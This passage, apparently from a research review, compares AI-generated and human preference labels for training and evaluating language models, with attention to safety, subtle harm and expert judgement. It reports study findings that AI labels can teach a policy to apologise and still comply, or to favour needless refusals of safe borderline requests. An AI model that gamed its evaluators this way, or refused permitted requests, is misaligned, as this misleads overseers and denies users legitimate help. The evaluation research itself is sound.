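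Human labels vary even more. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained the same 13-billion-parameter language model on 14 preference datasets and tested the results on six groups of skills. They mostly used direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on the preference pairs directly, without a separate reward model. The safety score combines a test of how often the policy writes toxic text with a test of whether it refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. Here are five of the datasets:

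| Training data | Pairs | Reasoning | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average of all six groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 47.8 | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | 9,686 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 90.7 | 44.5 | 56.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 labels | 19,465 | 49.1 | 57.7 | 89.5 | 46.3 | 56.9 |
| HH-RLHF, human labels | 158,530 | 46.0 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
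| Chatbot Arena 2024, human labels | 34,269 | 50.4 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-4 labels | 60,908 | 50.9 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

The two AlpacaFarm rows are the closest to a direct comparison, since both sets come from the same project. Their averages differ by 0.7 points. GPT-4's labels led to slightly better reasoning, truthfulness and instruction following, while the human labels led to slightly better safety, by 1.2 points. That pattern fits the hypothesis, but the evidence is weak. The GPT-4 set has twice as many pairs, so the two sets can't have had identical prompts and answers, and differences of a point or two could easily come from the randomness of a single training run.

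Safety scores varied far more among policies trained on human-labeled datasets than among those trained on AI-labeled and other synthetic ones. A policy trained on HH-RLHF scored 93.1 and one trained on the 2024 Chatbot Arena votes scored 58.1, while the policies trained on synthetic datasets all scored between 89.5 and 93.1. Ivison and colleagues suggest that Arena volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. The volunteers may instead dislike refusals and vote for whichever chatbot does what they asked, which would lower the refusal part of the score. The result agrees with the drop in Safety that Xu and colleagues saw when they trained an AI judge on Arena votes.

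The Arena policy's low average comes entirely from safety. On the other five groups of skills, it averaged 50.2, slightly above the starting model's 49.8. The failure was visible in the overall average only because safety made up a sixth of it and the drop in the safety score was very large.

The training method also changes the size of the effect. When Ivison and colleagues used the 2023 Arena votes to train a reward model and then used that model to train a policy, the policy's safety score was 79.4. Training directly on the same votes with DPO gave 67.3. A safety loss measured with DPO is therefore a poor estimate of the loss with a reward model, and most comparisons in this field that report results by category use DPO.

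The distinction between human and AI labelers is therefore rather coarse. Paid annotators who follow harmlessness instructions and volunteers who vote for the chatbot they prefer are both human labelers, but switching from one group to the other could change safety far more than switching from people to GPT-4.

### More popular answers, fewer good ones

AI labels may do more harm where an answer can be clearly right or wrong. In *HRLAIF*, a Tencent study, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used ChatGPT to label answers to 18,500 prompts in Chinese and English, then trained a reward model and a policy in the usual way. An outside team of about 20 people compared the new policy with the one it started from on 240 Chinese prompts in 12 categories. The evaluators recorded which answer they preferred and, separately, whether each answer was satisfactory, meaning honest, harmless and helpful.

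The evaluators preferred the new policy's answers 58.1% of the time, counting ties as half, but the share of satisfactory answers fell from 62.9% to 58.3%. The researchers looked at individual cases and found that the new policy mostly won by adding detail and polish to answers that were already good. In other cases, the extra detail introduced errors.

A few categories from the evaluation show how this worked out:

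| Category | Satisfactory before | Satisfactory after | Win rate against starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 80% | 65% | 57.5% |
| Extraction | 70% | 55% | 42.5% |
| Multiple choice | 60% | 55% | 62.5% |
| Reasoning | 40% | 30% | 52.5% |
| Open questions | 95% | 95% | 85.0% |
| Safety | 90% | 95% | 62.5% |

On classification, people preferred the new policy even though it gave satisfactory answers less often, so a developer tracking only the win rate would have recorded an improvement. Safety improved slightly, as it did in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

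Each category has about 20 prompts, so one answer changes a category's score by about 5 points, and the classification result depends on three answers. The overall drop is 11 answers out of 240, but it is believable because other measurements agree. Satisfaction kept falling with further training, to 54.6% at the last checkpoint, and the average over four standard tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics fell from 47.3 to 39.4 partway through training.

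The researchers traced the problem to the labels. They had people check 500 pairs from each main category and found that ChatGPT's labels were right 78% of the time on open questions but only 56% on mathematics and 48% on multiple choice, where it might as well have guessed. It tended to reward the more detailed and attractive answer. The remedy was to give the labeler the correct answers from the source datasets, so that it could first check whether each response had reached the right result. This raised its accuracy to 80% on mathematics and 82% on multiple choice. The policy trained on the improved labels satisfied evaluators 65.0% of the time and still won 56.9% of comparisons. (The new method also included some extra training on harmful prompts, so better labels may not account for the whole gain.)

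Poor labels in a category did not always make the policy worse there. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the policy trained on the original, nearly random mathematics labels improved somewhat, while the one trained on corrected labels did not.

HRLAIF has no human-trained model for comparison, so it can't show whether human annotators would have labeled the mathematics any better. ChatGPT's ability in 2024 is also weak evidence of how well a 2026 labeler would do.

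### When the answers change and not the labeler

*More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a striking gap between general ability and safety, though it did not test AI labels. The experiment kept the prompts fixed, varied who wrote the answers, and used DPO to train six language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on each version of the data.

In one version, the model being trained wrote all the candidate answers, and an existing reward model picked the best and worst. Another always treated GPT-4o's answer as preferred and the answer from the model being trained as rejected, without any person or AI comparing them. A third replaced GPT-4o's answers with ones that people had chosen in the original dataset. Other versions pooled answers from several models, and a baseline kept the original human-labeled pairs.

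For safety, the researchers used 10,000 prompts from a public safety dataset, then tested the trained models with 100 attack prompts meant to draw out harmful replies. GPT-4o judged whether each attack succeeded. Averaged over the six models, the attacks succeeded 14% of the time after training on answers the models had written themselves and 26% after training on the original human-labeled pairs. The success rate was 54% when the preferred answer always came from GPT-4o, and 57% when human-chosen answers were always preferred over self-written ones.

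The same human-approved answers produced a fairly safe model when paired with answers that people had rejected, and an unsafe one when paired with the model's own writing. The difference can't be due to the labels, and Wang and colleagues argue that the model learned a shortcut. A simple classifier could tell GPT-4o's answers from the model's own almost perfectly, and the training loss fell to nearly zero within a few steps, which suggests that the model was learning to recognize a style rather than what makes an answer safe. To find out which features of style were responsible, they matched the length of the answers, removed stray formatting and matched relevance to the prompt. None of these changes helped much, and removing the formatting made the attacks somewhat more successful.

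The other half of the finding, that general abilities held up, is weaker than it sounds. For each base model, the average score on five general tests stayed within about two points across versions of the training data. But those averages and the attack rates come from different trained models, because the models given the general tests were trained on a different set of 10,000 prompts, from UltraFeedback. The tests also consist largely of knowledge and common-sense questions, which preference training hardly affects. In Ivison and colleagues' comparison, factuality barely changed across all 14 datasets.

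The averages were also close here despite large differences on individual tests. Mistral-7B-v0.3 had a general average of 50% when trained with GPT-4o's answers as winners and 51% when trained on the original dataset. With GPT-4o's answers as winners, it scored ten points lower on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and eleven points higher on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

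Ivison and colleagues had found that the source of the answers mattered little. They selected 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts with answers from strong, middling or weak models, and the resulting policies had safety scores between 90.1 and 91.5. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because GPT-4 rated the UltraFeedback answers, so the model with the better reputation did not automatically win. Ivison and colleagues also did not test their policies with adversarial prompts.

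Researchers comparing human and AI labels should check where the answers came from. AI-labeled datasets often also contain answers from newer or more varied models, and a safety problem caused by those answers would look the same as one caused by the AI labeler.

### How close has anyone come to the full test?

Recent work uses better labelers and larger datasets, but it mostly reports one overall result. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) took about 155,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena and had Gemini 3 Flash, a recent Google model, choose between the same answers. Gemini agreed with the human vote 68% of the time. They then trained small reward models on either 45,000 of the human labels or 110,000 of Gemini's.

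The human labels gave a better result on held-out pairs than the AI labels, even though there were fewer than half as many. Mixing the two gave a result in between. Lee and colleagues' mixture had also failed to beat human labels alone. The mixture did better than human labels alone only when the researchers used a small trusted dataset to learn how much weight to give each training pair.

The two training sets contained different pairs, but both were random samples from the same pool, which makes the difference less of a concern. A bigger problem is that Driss and colleagues report the loss on the test pairs, which rises steeply when a reward model is confident and wrong. Training on labels from an AI that labels similar cases consistently may make a reward model more confident than training on divided human votes. The AI-trained model could therefore have a clearly worse loss but only slightly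 worse accuracy. The instructions to Gemini listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity but didn't mention harm, so a poor result on safety prompts would partly reflect those instructions.

In a study that did keep the pairs fixed, which labels produced the better policy depended on the training method. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) describes replacing the original HH-RLHF labels with those of a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity. With a training method called IPO, the policy trained on the probe's labels won 76.2% of comparisons with one trained on 50,000 original labels in a small human evaluation. With DPO, which is more sensitive to label errors, the policy trained on the original labels did better.

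Work on cleaning preference data already uses nearly the procedure needed to compare AI and human labels. In one method from *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), GPT-4o scores both answers in a labeled pair, and the researchers flip the label if the rejected answer scores higher. Except for ties, this turns a human-labeled dataset into an AI-labeled one with the same prompts and answers.

No published experiment appears to have matched a human-trained and an AI-trained reward model on overall accuracy and then compared them category by category. The HH-RLHF relabeling comes closest, but its two models came close in overall accuracy only by accident, all of its test prompts were about safety, and its two sets of labels followed different instructions. Cost is no longer much of an obstacle, since relabeling all 155,000 Arena pairs would cost under $1,600 at Lambert's price of less than a cent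 per AI label.

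## Are AI labels less reliable on safety-critical and subtly harmful prompts?

Researchers often use a language model as a judge to grade the answers in a safety experiment, then have people check a sample of its grades. A judge does nearly the same job as an AI labeler, so these checks give some idea of where AI labels go wrong. They are limited as evidence because most judges mark single answers as safe or unsafe, while a preference label requires choosing between two answers.

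### What a labeler has to notice

When a request is openly harmful, such as one for a phishing email, the labeler knows from the request what a bad answer would contain and only has to check for it. Wording can still mislead the labeler, since an answer can open with an apology and then include the harmful content, or introduce a guide and not include one.

Refusing a borderline request can be wrong, and so can complying with it. Suppose a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. A refusal leaves the household at risk, but detailed instructions for making toxic gas would help a poisoner. The best answer names the combinations to avoid without giving those instructions. The labeler has to recognize that this limited answer is better than either extreme.

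A plausible answer to an innocent question can also be harmful. The fluent answer about knee pain doesn't look alarming, so a labeler will catch the harm only if they know about the drug interaction and notice that the warning is missing.

### Openly harmful requests

AI judges agreed with people more than 90% of the time in several recent checks. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), GPT-4o mini matched human labels on 93% of 200 responses, and most of its errors were harmful responses that it labeled safe. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports about 94% agreement between people and a majority vote of AI judges. That sample had 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses in each language, so a judge that called everything safe would have scored only about 50%.

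*MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o with 35 human annotators. GPT-4o rated the severity of requests on a written four-level scale (no harm, minor harm, irreversible harm, and lethal or catastrophic harm). It matched the annotators' majority verdict 93.9% of the time, which is very good for a scale of this kind. But the requests it rated were plainly worded. When Shi and colleagues disguised a request with euphemisms, they reused the plain version's score, so the result doesn't show how well GPT-4o rates disguised requests. GPT-4o also judged whether answers contained harmful content, and matched people 92.2% of the time.

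Choosing the safer of two answers appears harder. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) gave 11 language models 2,303 pairs of answers that trained safety annotators had already labeled. The models matched the annotators on 62% to 71% of the pairs. Agreement ranged from 66% to 78% on child sexual abuse material and from 47% to 59% on self-harm, although only 108 pairs covered self-harm.

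Some of these disagreements come from differences in the instructions. The models had to declare a tie whenever two answers were equally safe, while the annotators were encouraged to pick the higher-quality one, so a model could judge safety correctly and still be marked wrong. The annotators also had a detailed rubric that the models did not have.

In the same study, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant copied individual answers and added an apology to the start of each copy. One answer was a set of tweets promoting the chemtrail conspiracy theory, and its copy began with a sentence declining to respond. Both versions contain the same misinformation, so the correct verdict is a tie. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic copy 97 percentage points more often than the original, and GPT-4o chose it 83 points more often. Command R Plus was almost unaffected, and the smaller Command R preferred the original by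 49 points.

The effect was smaller when the two answers came from different models, as they would in most preference data. In that case, adding an apology to all of one model's answers raised its win rate by up to 15 points. A reward model trained on such labels could learn to reward the apology itself, and a policy could then learn to apologize but still comply. Making the wording longer without changing the meaning had little effect in these comparisons.

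A panel of three models with opposing biases was much less sensitive to apologies than most single judges, but it was still somewhat sensitive. All 11 judges date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant didn't test the apologies on people, who might also be swayed by some of them.

Judges can also overrate harm. In *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), they did so for replies that promised a step-by-step guide and then stopped, though they were good at telling refusals and safe redirections from harmful answers.

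### When 85% agreement means almost nothing

High agreement is easy to reach if nearly every answer gets the same label. Here are two invented tests, each with 1,000 answers and the same two judges, A and B:

| Topic | Both mark safe | Only A marks unsafe | Only B marks unsafe | Both mark unsafe | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | 846 | 74 | 74 | 6 | 85.2% | 85.3% | −0.01 |
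| Violence | 426 | 74 | 74 | 426 | 85.2% | 50.0% | 0.70 |

On financial advice, each judge marks 80 answers unsafe, but they agree on only 6 of them, about as many as if each had picked its 80 at random. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for chance agreement with the same formula as the error-consistency measure used earlier for pairs of models. Here, chance agreement is how often the judges would agree if each kept its own mix of labels but assigned them at random. For financial advice that is $0.92^2 + 0.08^2 = 0.853$, so the judges do no better than chance. For violence, where the labels split evenly, the same raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.70.

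This happens in real data, though usually less severely. In Shi and colleagues' study, GPT-4o and the annotators agreed 93.3% of the time on whether an answer was relevant to the request, but kappa was only 0.63 because most answers were relevant. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), two AI judges agreed on 95.2% of safety labels, with a kappa of 0.67. The main judge and a human annotator had a higher kappa, 0.86, on a sample that deliberately included more unsafe responses.

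Preference labels mostly avoid the problem. Developers can shuffle the order of the two answers, so "1" and "2" are each correct about half the time and chance agreement stays near 50%. But much of the evidence that AI judges judge safety well comes from safe-or-unsafe labels, where the problem can be serious.

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, studied it directly. They had GPT-4o mini answer 300 questions that called for regulated advice or automated decisions, such as estimating a credit score, and 56 questions about violence and other overt harms. Six AI judges then answered yes-or-no questions about each response. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works much like kappa but allows more than two judges. These are some of the results in English:

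| Question | Advice: raw agreement | Advice: alpha | Violence: raw agreement | Violence: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the response refuse? | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95.5% | 0.90 |
| Is it helpful? | 90.1% | 0.19 | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| Does it give warnings? | 82.2% | 0.13 | 80.6% | 0.52 |
| Is it safe? | 73.8% | −0.04 | 92.0% | 0.60 |

The judges agreed on helpfulness about 90% of the time in both groups, but alpha was 0.19 for advice and 0.78 for violence. The judges called nearly all the advice helpful, so they would have agreed on most of it by chance.

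However, uneven labels can't explain the difference on safety. With two labels, alpha is $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e = 2p(1-p)$ is the disagreement expected by chance if the rarer label has share $p$. Solving for $p$ from the published figures gives about 15% for the safety verdicts on advice and 11% for those on violence. The labels were about equally uneven, but the judges could agree on which responses were unsafe only for the violent questions.

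One judge may account for most of that disagreement. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the advice unsafe, reasoning that a language model should not give such advice at all. If five judges called every response safe and the sixth called every response unsafe, raw agreement would be 67% and alpha would be −0.20, even though every judge was consistent. The low alpha therefore shows that these judges apply different standards, and a reward model would learn the standard of whichever labeler the developer chose. But if a judge that considers all financial advice unsafe had to choose between two answers, it might still prefer the one with a warning.

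The study had no human labels, so it can't show which judge was right or whether people would have agreed any better.

### Counting only the severe cases

Another approach is to ignore the routine cases and count how often a judge misses a severe one. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, call this the critical-miss rate:

$$\text{critical-miss rate} = \frac{\text{severe cases that the judge marks as low severity or passing}}{\text{all severe cases}}$$

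In one experiment, an AI questioned another over several turns about eight Norwegian safety and legal scenarios, and a judge model graded the conversations for severity. The smallest judge, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, had a critical-miss rate of 44%, compared with about 10% for both the 35-billion and 122-billion versions.

The difference would barely affect overall accuracy because severe conversations are a small share of the data. If 50 of 1,000 conversations are severe, a 44% critical-miss rate lowers accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, and a 10% rate lowers it by 0.5.

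This experiment used GPT-5, the largest judge, as the reference instead of people. GPT-5 had a critical-miss rate of 4% against its own reruns, so some of the larger judges' 10% rate is probably noise in the reference. The bigger concern is that when GPT-5 overlooks a harm, a smaller judge that also overlooks it counts as correct, and one that catches it gets no credit. The results still suggest that the choice of AI labeler matters a great deal, at least among small models.

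### Borderline requests

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, to sort about 2.5 million chatbot responses by type. One type was "safe redirection", which means withholding the harmful part and offering a safe alternative, and is often the right response to a borderline request. The model labeled every response three times, using differently worded versions of the same instructions. One person labeled a separate sample of 105 responses.

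| Type of response | All three AI labels agree | AI matches the human label |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 80.2% | 35 of 38 |
| Clarifying question | 78.8% | 14 of 15 |
| Refusal | 62.3% | 18 of 21 |
| Safe redirection | 48.3% | 5 of 27 |

The judge had the most trouble with safe redirection. Of the 22 safe redirections it missed, it labeled 15 as compliance and 6 as refusal. A preference labeler that made the same mistakes could penalize a good answer for helping with something harmful or for not helping at all.

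The human labels weren't entirely reliable either. Gupta and Tanwisuth used AI assistance to review the disagreements and found that 7 of the 22 responses only gave information, which doesn't count as safe redirection under the written rubric. Three more couldn't be settled without the original request. That leaves 12 clear mistakes by the judge. Even after these exclusions, it recognized only about 5 of 17 safe redirections.

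The judge also had a harder task than a preference labeler would. It was given only the response, not the request, and had to choose one label even when a response mixed refusal with help. GPT-4o did much better in Shi and colleagues' study, where it was given the request and answered a separate question about whether the response offered a safe alternative. Its answers matched people's 88.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.75. So the weakness probably comes more from the small judge and the difficult format than from AI labels in general.

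AI labelers may also mistake safe responses to borderline requests for unsafe ones. In *SARSteer* (2025), which concerns models that take spoken input, an AI judge missed only 3 of the 186 responses that people considered unsafe. But it flagged 43 of the 314 they considered safe, because it reacted to the topic instead of the content of the response. A labeler that makes this mistake would teach a reward model to favor needless refusals, the same weakness that appeared in the HH-RLHF relabeling experiment.

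### Would a written rule beat a hurried annotator?

Supporters of AI labels can argue that most of these comparisons are unfair because they treat human labels as correct. Some of those labels come from people who are tired, paid by the task, or unsure what the instructions mean. An AI labeler can apply the same written rule to every pair without tiring or rushing.

Some evidence supports this. Gupta and Tanwisuth's human rater had written definitions and completed 30 practice responses, but still strayed from the rubric in at least 7 of 105 cases. In the HH-RLHF experiment, the rule-based AI labels did at least as well as the human ones on prompts that called for a refusal. Shi and colleagues' severity scale is also a written rule, and GPT-4o applied it much as the majority of annotators did.

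AI labels compare less favorably with those of careful people. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's data, specialists labeled the pairs involving child sexual abuse material, and two of them agreed on 97% of those pairs. The AI judges matched the final human labels at most 78% of the time, though different instructions about ties explain part of the gap. None of these studies has a rule-following AI and hurried annotators label the same pairs and then checks both against careful experts, which would be necessary to support the argument.

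A rule also works best if it specifies what to look for. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest replacing the broad question of which answer is safer with narrower ones, such as whether an answer contains misinformation. That should help with openly harmful requests. A rule for catching a missing warning is harder to write, because the writer has to know in advance which warning the answer needs.

### Harm hidden in a plausible answer

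Vishnubhotla and colleagues came close to testing this. They read some of the verdicts of one judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found responses that stated a credit score range or decided a visa extension in a single confident sentence, without any caveat. The judge often failed to flag the missing warning, even though one of the questions it had to answer was whether the response gave any. In one case it marked a response safe in English but its Hindi translation unsafe for lacking a warning. They concluded that this judge was better at detecting what was present than what was missing.

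The warfarin pair requires that skill. But they looked at only part of the data, and omitting a disclaimer from a credit estimate is much less dangerous than omitting a drug warning. A preference labeler would also see the two answers side by side, and the second answer's warning might help it notice that the first lacks one.

Other studies also suggest that subtle harm is harder for AI judges to detect. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), an AI judge reviewing 270 responses missed 26 subtle harms that human experts caught, about 13% of all violations in the sample.

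*AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) tested 20 models on 2,123 conversations between users and Replika, a companion chatbot. The models had to put each conversation into one of eight categories of harm or mark it as harmless. Accuracy ranged from 26% for Llama 3 8B to 86% for GPT-4o, with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 83%. The stronger models identified explicit harm well but had trouble with manipulation, such as making a user feel guilty about logging off. Most models also flagged too many harmless conversations.

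These scores probably make the models look better than they are, because AI helped create the test in two ways. Ren and colleagues used six language models to search almost 44,000 conversation snippets for potentially harmful ones. The human annotator saw a conversation only if at least four of the six had flagged it, so the test left out any harm that most of them missed. The annotator, who worked alone, also revised their initial labels after seeing the models' predictions. Before that revision, agreement between the annotator and the models' most common answer was only 0.59, measured by kappa.

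Any test of hidden harm faces a similar difficulty, because it leaves out the harms its judges can't see, whether AI judges choose the examples or ordinary annotators label them. In a fair test, experts would write or verify answers with known flaws, and then AI labelers and typical annotators would each judge them without help.

The evidence covers openly harmful requests fairly well, and the better AI judges usually agree with people on them, except when apologies or other surface cues sway the judges. There is less evidence on borderline requests, and the results depend heavily on the judge and its instructions. These studies suggest that AI labelers will miss some hidden harms, but they don't show that the people who normally label preference data would miss fewer.

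## Are AI labels less reliable when judging takes expert knowledge or the answers are close?

The warfarin pair is hard only for people who lack a pharmacist's knowledge. Other pairs are hard because the two answers are about equally good, and knowing more doesn't help much. Test sets often put both kinds in one "hard" category, but a developer should treat them differently, because better-informed labelers fix only the first problem. A wrong label does less harm, though, when the two answers really are about equally good.

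### Expert pairs and close pairs

Three examples show how knowledge and closeness can come apart:

- An easy expert pair: the warfarin pair, on which pharmacists would nearly all agree.
- A hard everyday pair: two wedding toasts for a sister, both warm and well written. Anyone can judge them, and people will split.
- A pair that is both: two answers that each warn against ibuprofen, one suggesting acetaminophen and the other a pain-relief gel, with sensible cautions. Most people can't judge this pair, and pharmacists may disagree about it.

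To sort real pairs this way, a researcher needs labels from several experts and several lay people on each pair. If the experts agree with one another but lay people often choose differently, judging the pair takes expertise. If the experts disagree with one another, the answers are close.

An AI labeler may disagree with experts because it lacks their knowledge or because the answers are close. Its rate of agreement with experts doesn't separate these causes, so it is more useful when compared with how often experts agree with each other. If the AI matches experts on 68% of pairs and two experts match each other on 95%, the AI is probably missing something they know. If the experts match each other on only 70%, the AI does about as well as another expert would.

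### Dietitians, psychologists and lay users

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) recruited ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. Each group compared pairs of answers to 25 questions in its own field, one answer from GPT-4o and one from GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4 judged the same pairs twice, once with ordinary instructions and once with instructions to act as an expert in the field. The team then gave the pairs to ten lay users per field, recruited through an online service.

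| Who agrees with whom | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| AI judge with experts | 64% | 60% |
| AI judge acting as an expert, with experts | 68% | 64% |
| AI judge with lay users | 80% | 80% |
| AI judge acting as an expert, with lay users | 76% | 76% |

The AI judge agrees with an expert 7 to 12 percentage points less often than a second expert does. This gap is real, but much smaller than a reader would infer from the 64% and 68% agreement rates by assuming that experts always agree with each other.

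The judge agreed with lay users considerably more often than with experts. Szymanski and colleagues report that this difference is highly significant, but their test seems to count every person's rating as separate evidence, even though the judge gave only one verdict per question. If each of the 50 questions counts once, the difference is 18 points, or about two standard errors, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

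The written explanations help account for this. GPT-4 tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts often preferred short answers that a client could follow. GPT-4 also overlooked errors and omissions that the experts noticed. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told the user what condition they probably had based on a couple of vague symptoms. The problem was often an omission, as in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study, where the judge failed to flag missing caveats.

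A later study, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026), asked experts, lay users and five language models to write criteria for judging answers about nutrition and mathematics teaching, rather than to choose between answers. The experts wrote criteria about facts and preventing misconceptions. Lay users cared more about whether an answer was usable and well presented, and the language models mostly listed procedural checks on what the prompt had asked for. After reading the answers, experts added criteria in response to errors and lay users added criteria in response to gaps, but the language models did neither.

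### Which people would the AI replace?

Developers rarely hire dietitians to label preference data. If they would otherwise use crowd workers, it matters whether AI labels are closer to expert judgement than crowd labels are, but the agreement rates in the table don't show this. In dietetics, the AI judge matched lay users 80% of the time and experts 64% of the time. With only two answers to choose from, lay users could have matched the experts anywhere from 44% to 84% of the time, so they could have been much worse or much better than the AI.

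Whether AI labels seem less reliable can depend on which people they are compared with. Suppose that in 100 pairs like the warfarin one, pharmacists choose the warning answer 95 times, an AI labeler 85 times and crowd workers 40 times. The AI's labels would be worse than the pharmacists' but far better than the crowd workers'. But if crowd workers also supplied the reference labels for the test, the AI labeler would match them on only about 43 pairs (assuming independent choices) and would appear to do worse than guessing.

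*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 language models with human annotators on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets. Where people had given graded scores, every model's scores correlated better with those of non-experts than with those of experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely more on surface features, as language models do, but they call this speculative.

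A bigger weakness of the comparison is that the experts and non-experts mostly judged different things. GPT-4o's correlation was 0.66 with non-experts who rated whether a line fitted a telephone conversation, and 0.22 with experts who rated recent English-to-German translations. Translation quality may simply be harder to score. Both groups rated the safety of one set of 350 chatbot conversations, and there GPT-4o's kappa was almost the same with the experts (−0.20) as with the crowd (−0.22), with both values worse than chance. JUDGE-BENCH therefore gives the idea only weak support. The study of dietitians and psychologists is better evidence because experts and non-experts judged the same answers.

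### High scores and wrong rankings

Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, collected far more expert ratings. Three people with psychiatric training scored ten responses to each of 1,000 counseling messages, rating seven qualities from 1 to 5. Four AI judges (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini) scored the same responses. The resulting dataset is called MentalAlign-70k.

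To compare the judges with the experts, the team averaged each responding model's scores over all the conversations and calculated an intraclass correlation, a measure of how consistently raters score the same things:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{MS_R - MS_E}{MS_R + (k-1)\,MS_E}$$

$MS_R$ measures how much the responding models differ from one another, $MS_E$ measures the disagreement that remains after allowing for some raters being more generous overall, and $k$ is the number of raters. A value of 1 means that judge and experts differ by at most a constant amount. These are the results for five of the seven qualities:

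| Quality | Experts' average scores, lowest to highest model | AI judges' scores minus experts' | Consistency with experts (ICC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 3.07 to 4.51 | +0.25 to +0.77 | 0.85 to 0.95 |
| Informativeness | 3.32 to 4.76 | −0.14 to +0.46 | 0.86 to 0.92 |
| Empathy | 3.62 to 4.60 | +0.58 to +0.82 | 0.84 to 0.91 |
| Relevance | 4.08 to 4.89 | +0.05 to +0.43 | 0.31 to 0.73 |
| Safety | 4.46 to 4.96 | +0.12 to +0.25 | 0.26 to 0.69 |

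The judges inflated empathy scores most, but this matters little for preference labels, because a judge that adds 0.8 to every empathy score still picks the same winner. Badawi and colleagues warn that the empathy rankings are less certain than they look because the confidence intervals are wide. Safety and relevance are still the greater concern, because the judges often ranked the responding models differently from the experts on those two criteria.

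The AI judges' low consistency on safety in counseling may come from missing expertise, but the first column suggests that close answers could explain some or all of it. The experts gave every model a high safety score, with only half a point between the best and the worst, compared with almost a point and a half for guidance. When $MS_R$ is that small, minor disagreements are enough to change the models' order. The judges' individual safety scores were also nearer to the experts' than their scores for any other quality.

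These correlations also compare averages over 1,000 conversations. They measure whether an AI judge would rank chatbots as experts do, and ranking chatbots is easier than choosing the better of two particular answers.

### Four judges and two clinicians

Newer models have been tested on a task much like spotting the missing drug warning. Afrasyab (July 2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, took 50 health conversations, deleted the second half of the user's last message and had four chatbots answer. A good response would acknowledge that information was missing, ask for it or avoid committing to a firm answer. Two independent clinicians and four AI judges decided whether each of 50 sampled responses had done any of these.

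| Rater | Responses rated appropriate | Kappa with stricter clinician | Kappa with more lenient clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| More lenient clinician | 70% | 0.47 | |
| Stricter clinician | 52% | | 0.47 |

All four AI judges were more permissive than the stricter clinician. Compared with the more lenient clinician, only GPT-5.5 was clearly more permissive, and Grok was slightly stricter. Grok agreed with each clinician about as well as the clinicians agreed with each other. With 50 responses the uncertainty is large, but the choice of AI judge seems to matter as much here as the choice between an AI judge and a clinician.

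Agreement among the judges was no guarantee. They unanimously approved 31 responses, and the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of those.

Some of the test prompts were poor. The automatic deletion often stopped in the middle of a word, and a few prompts asked for rewriting or paperwork, where there was no medical judgement to make. But the judges' leniency relative to the human majority was greater on the 28 responses where Afrasyab considered clinically relevant information to be truly missing. (Afrasyab, a physician, was also the third member of that majority.)

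As in most of the safety studies, the judges graded one response at a time. A lenient judge choosing between two responses might find the cautious answer and the overconfident one equally acceptable, and then choose the one that reads better.

### Lending the labeler an expert's checklist

AI graders agree more with experts when experts have already written down what to look for. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, physicians write criteria and an AI grader decides whether a response meets each one. Researchers measure the grader's agreement with physicians by macro F1, which scores the "met" and "not met" decisions separately and averages the two, so a grader can't do well by always giving the more common verdict.

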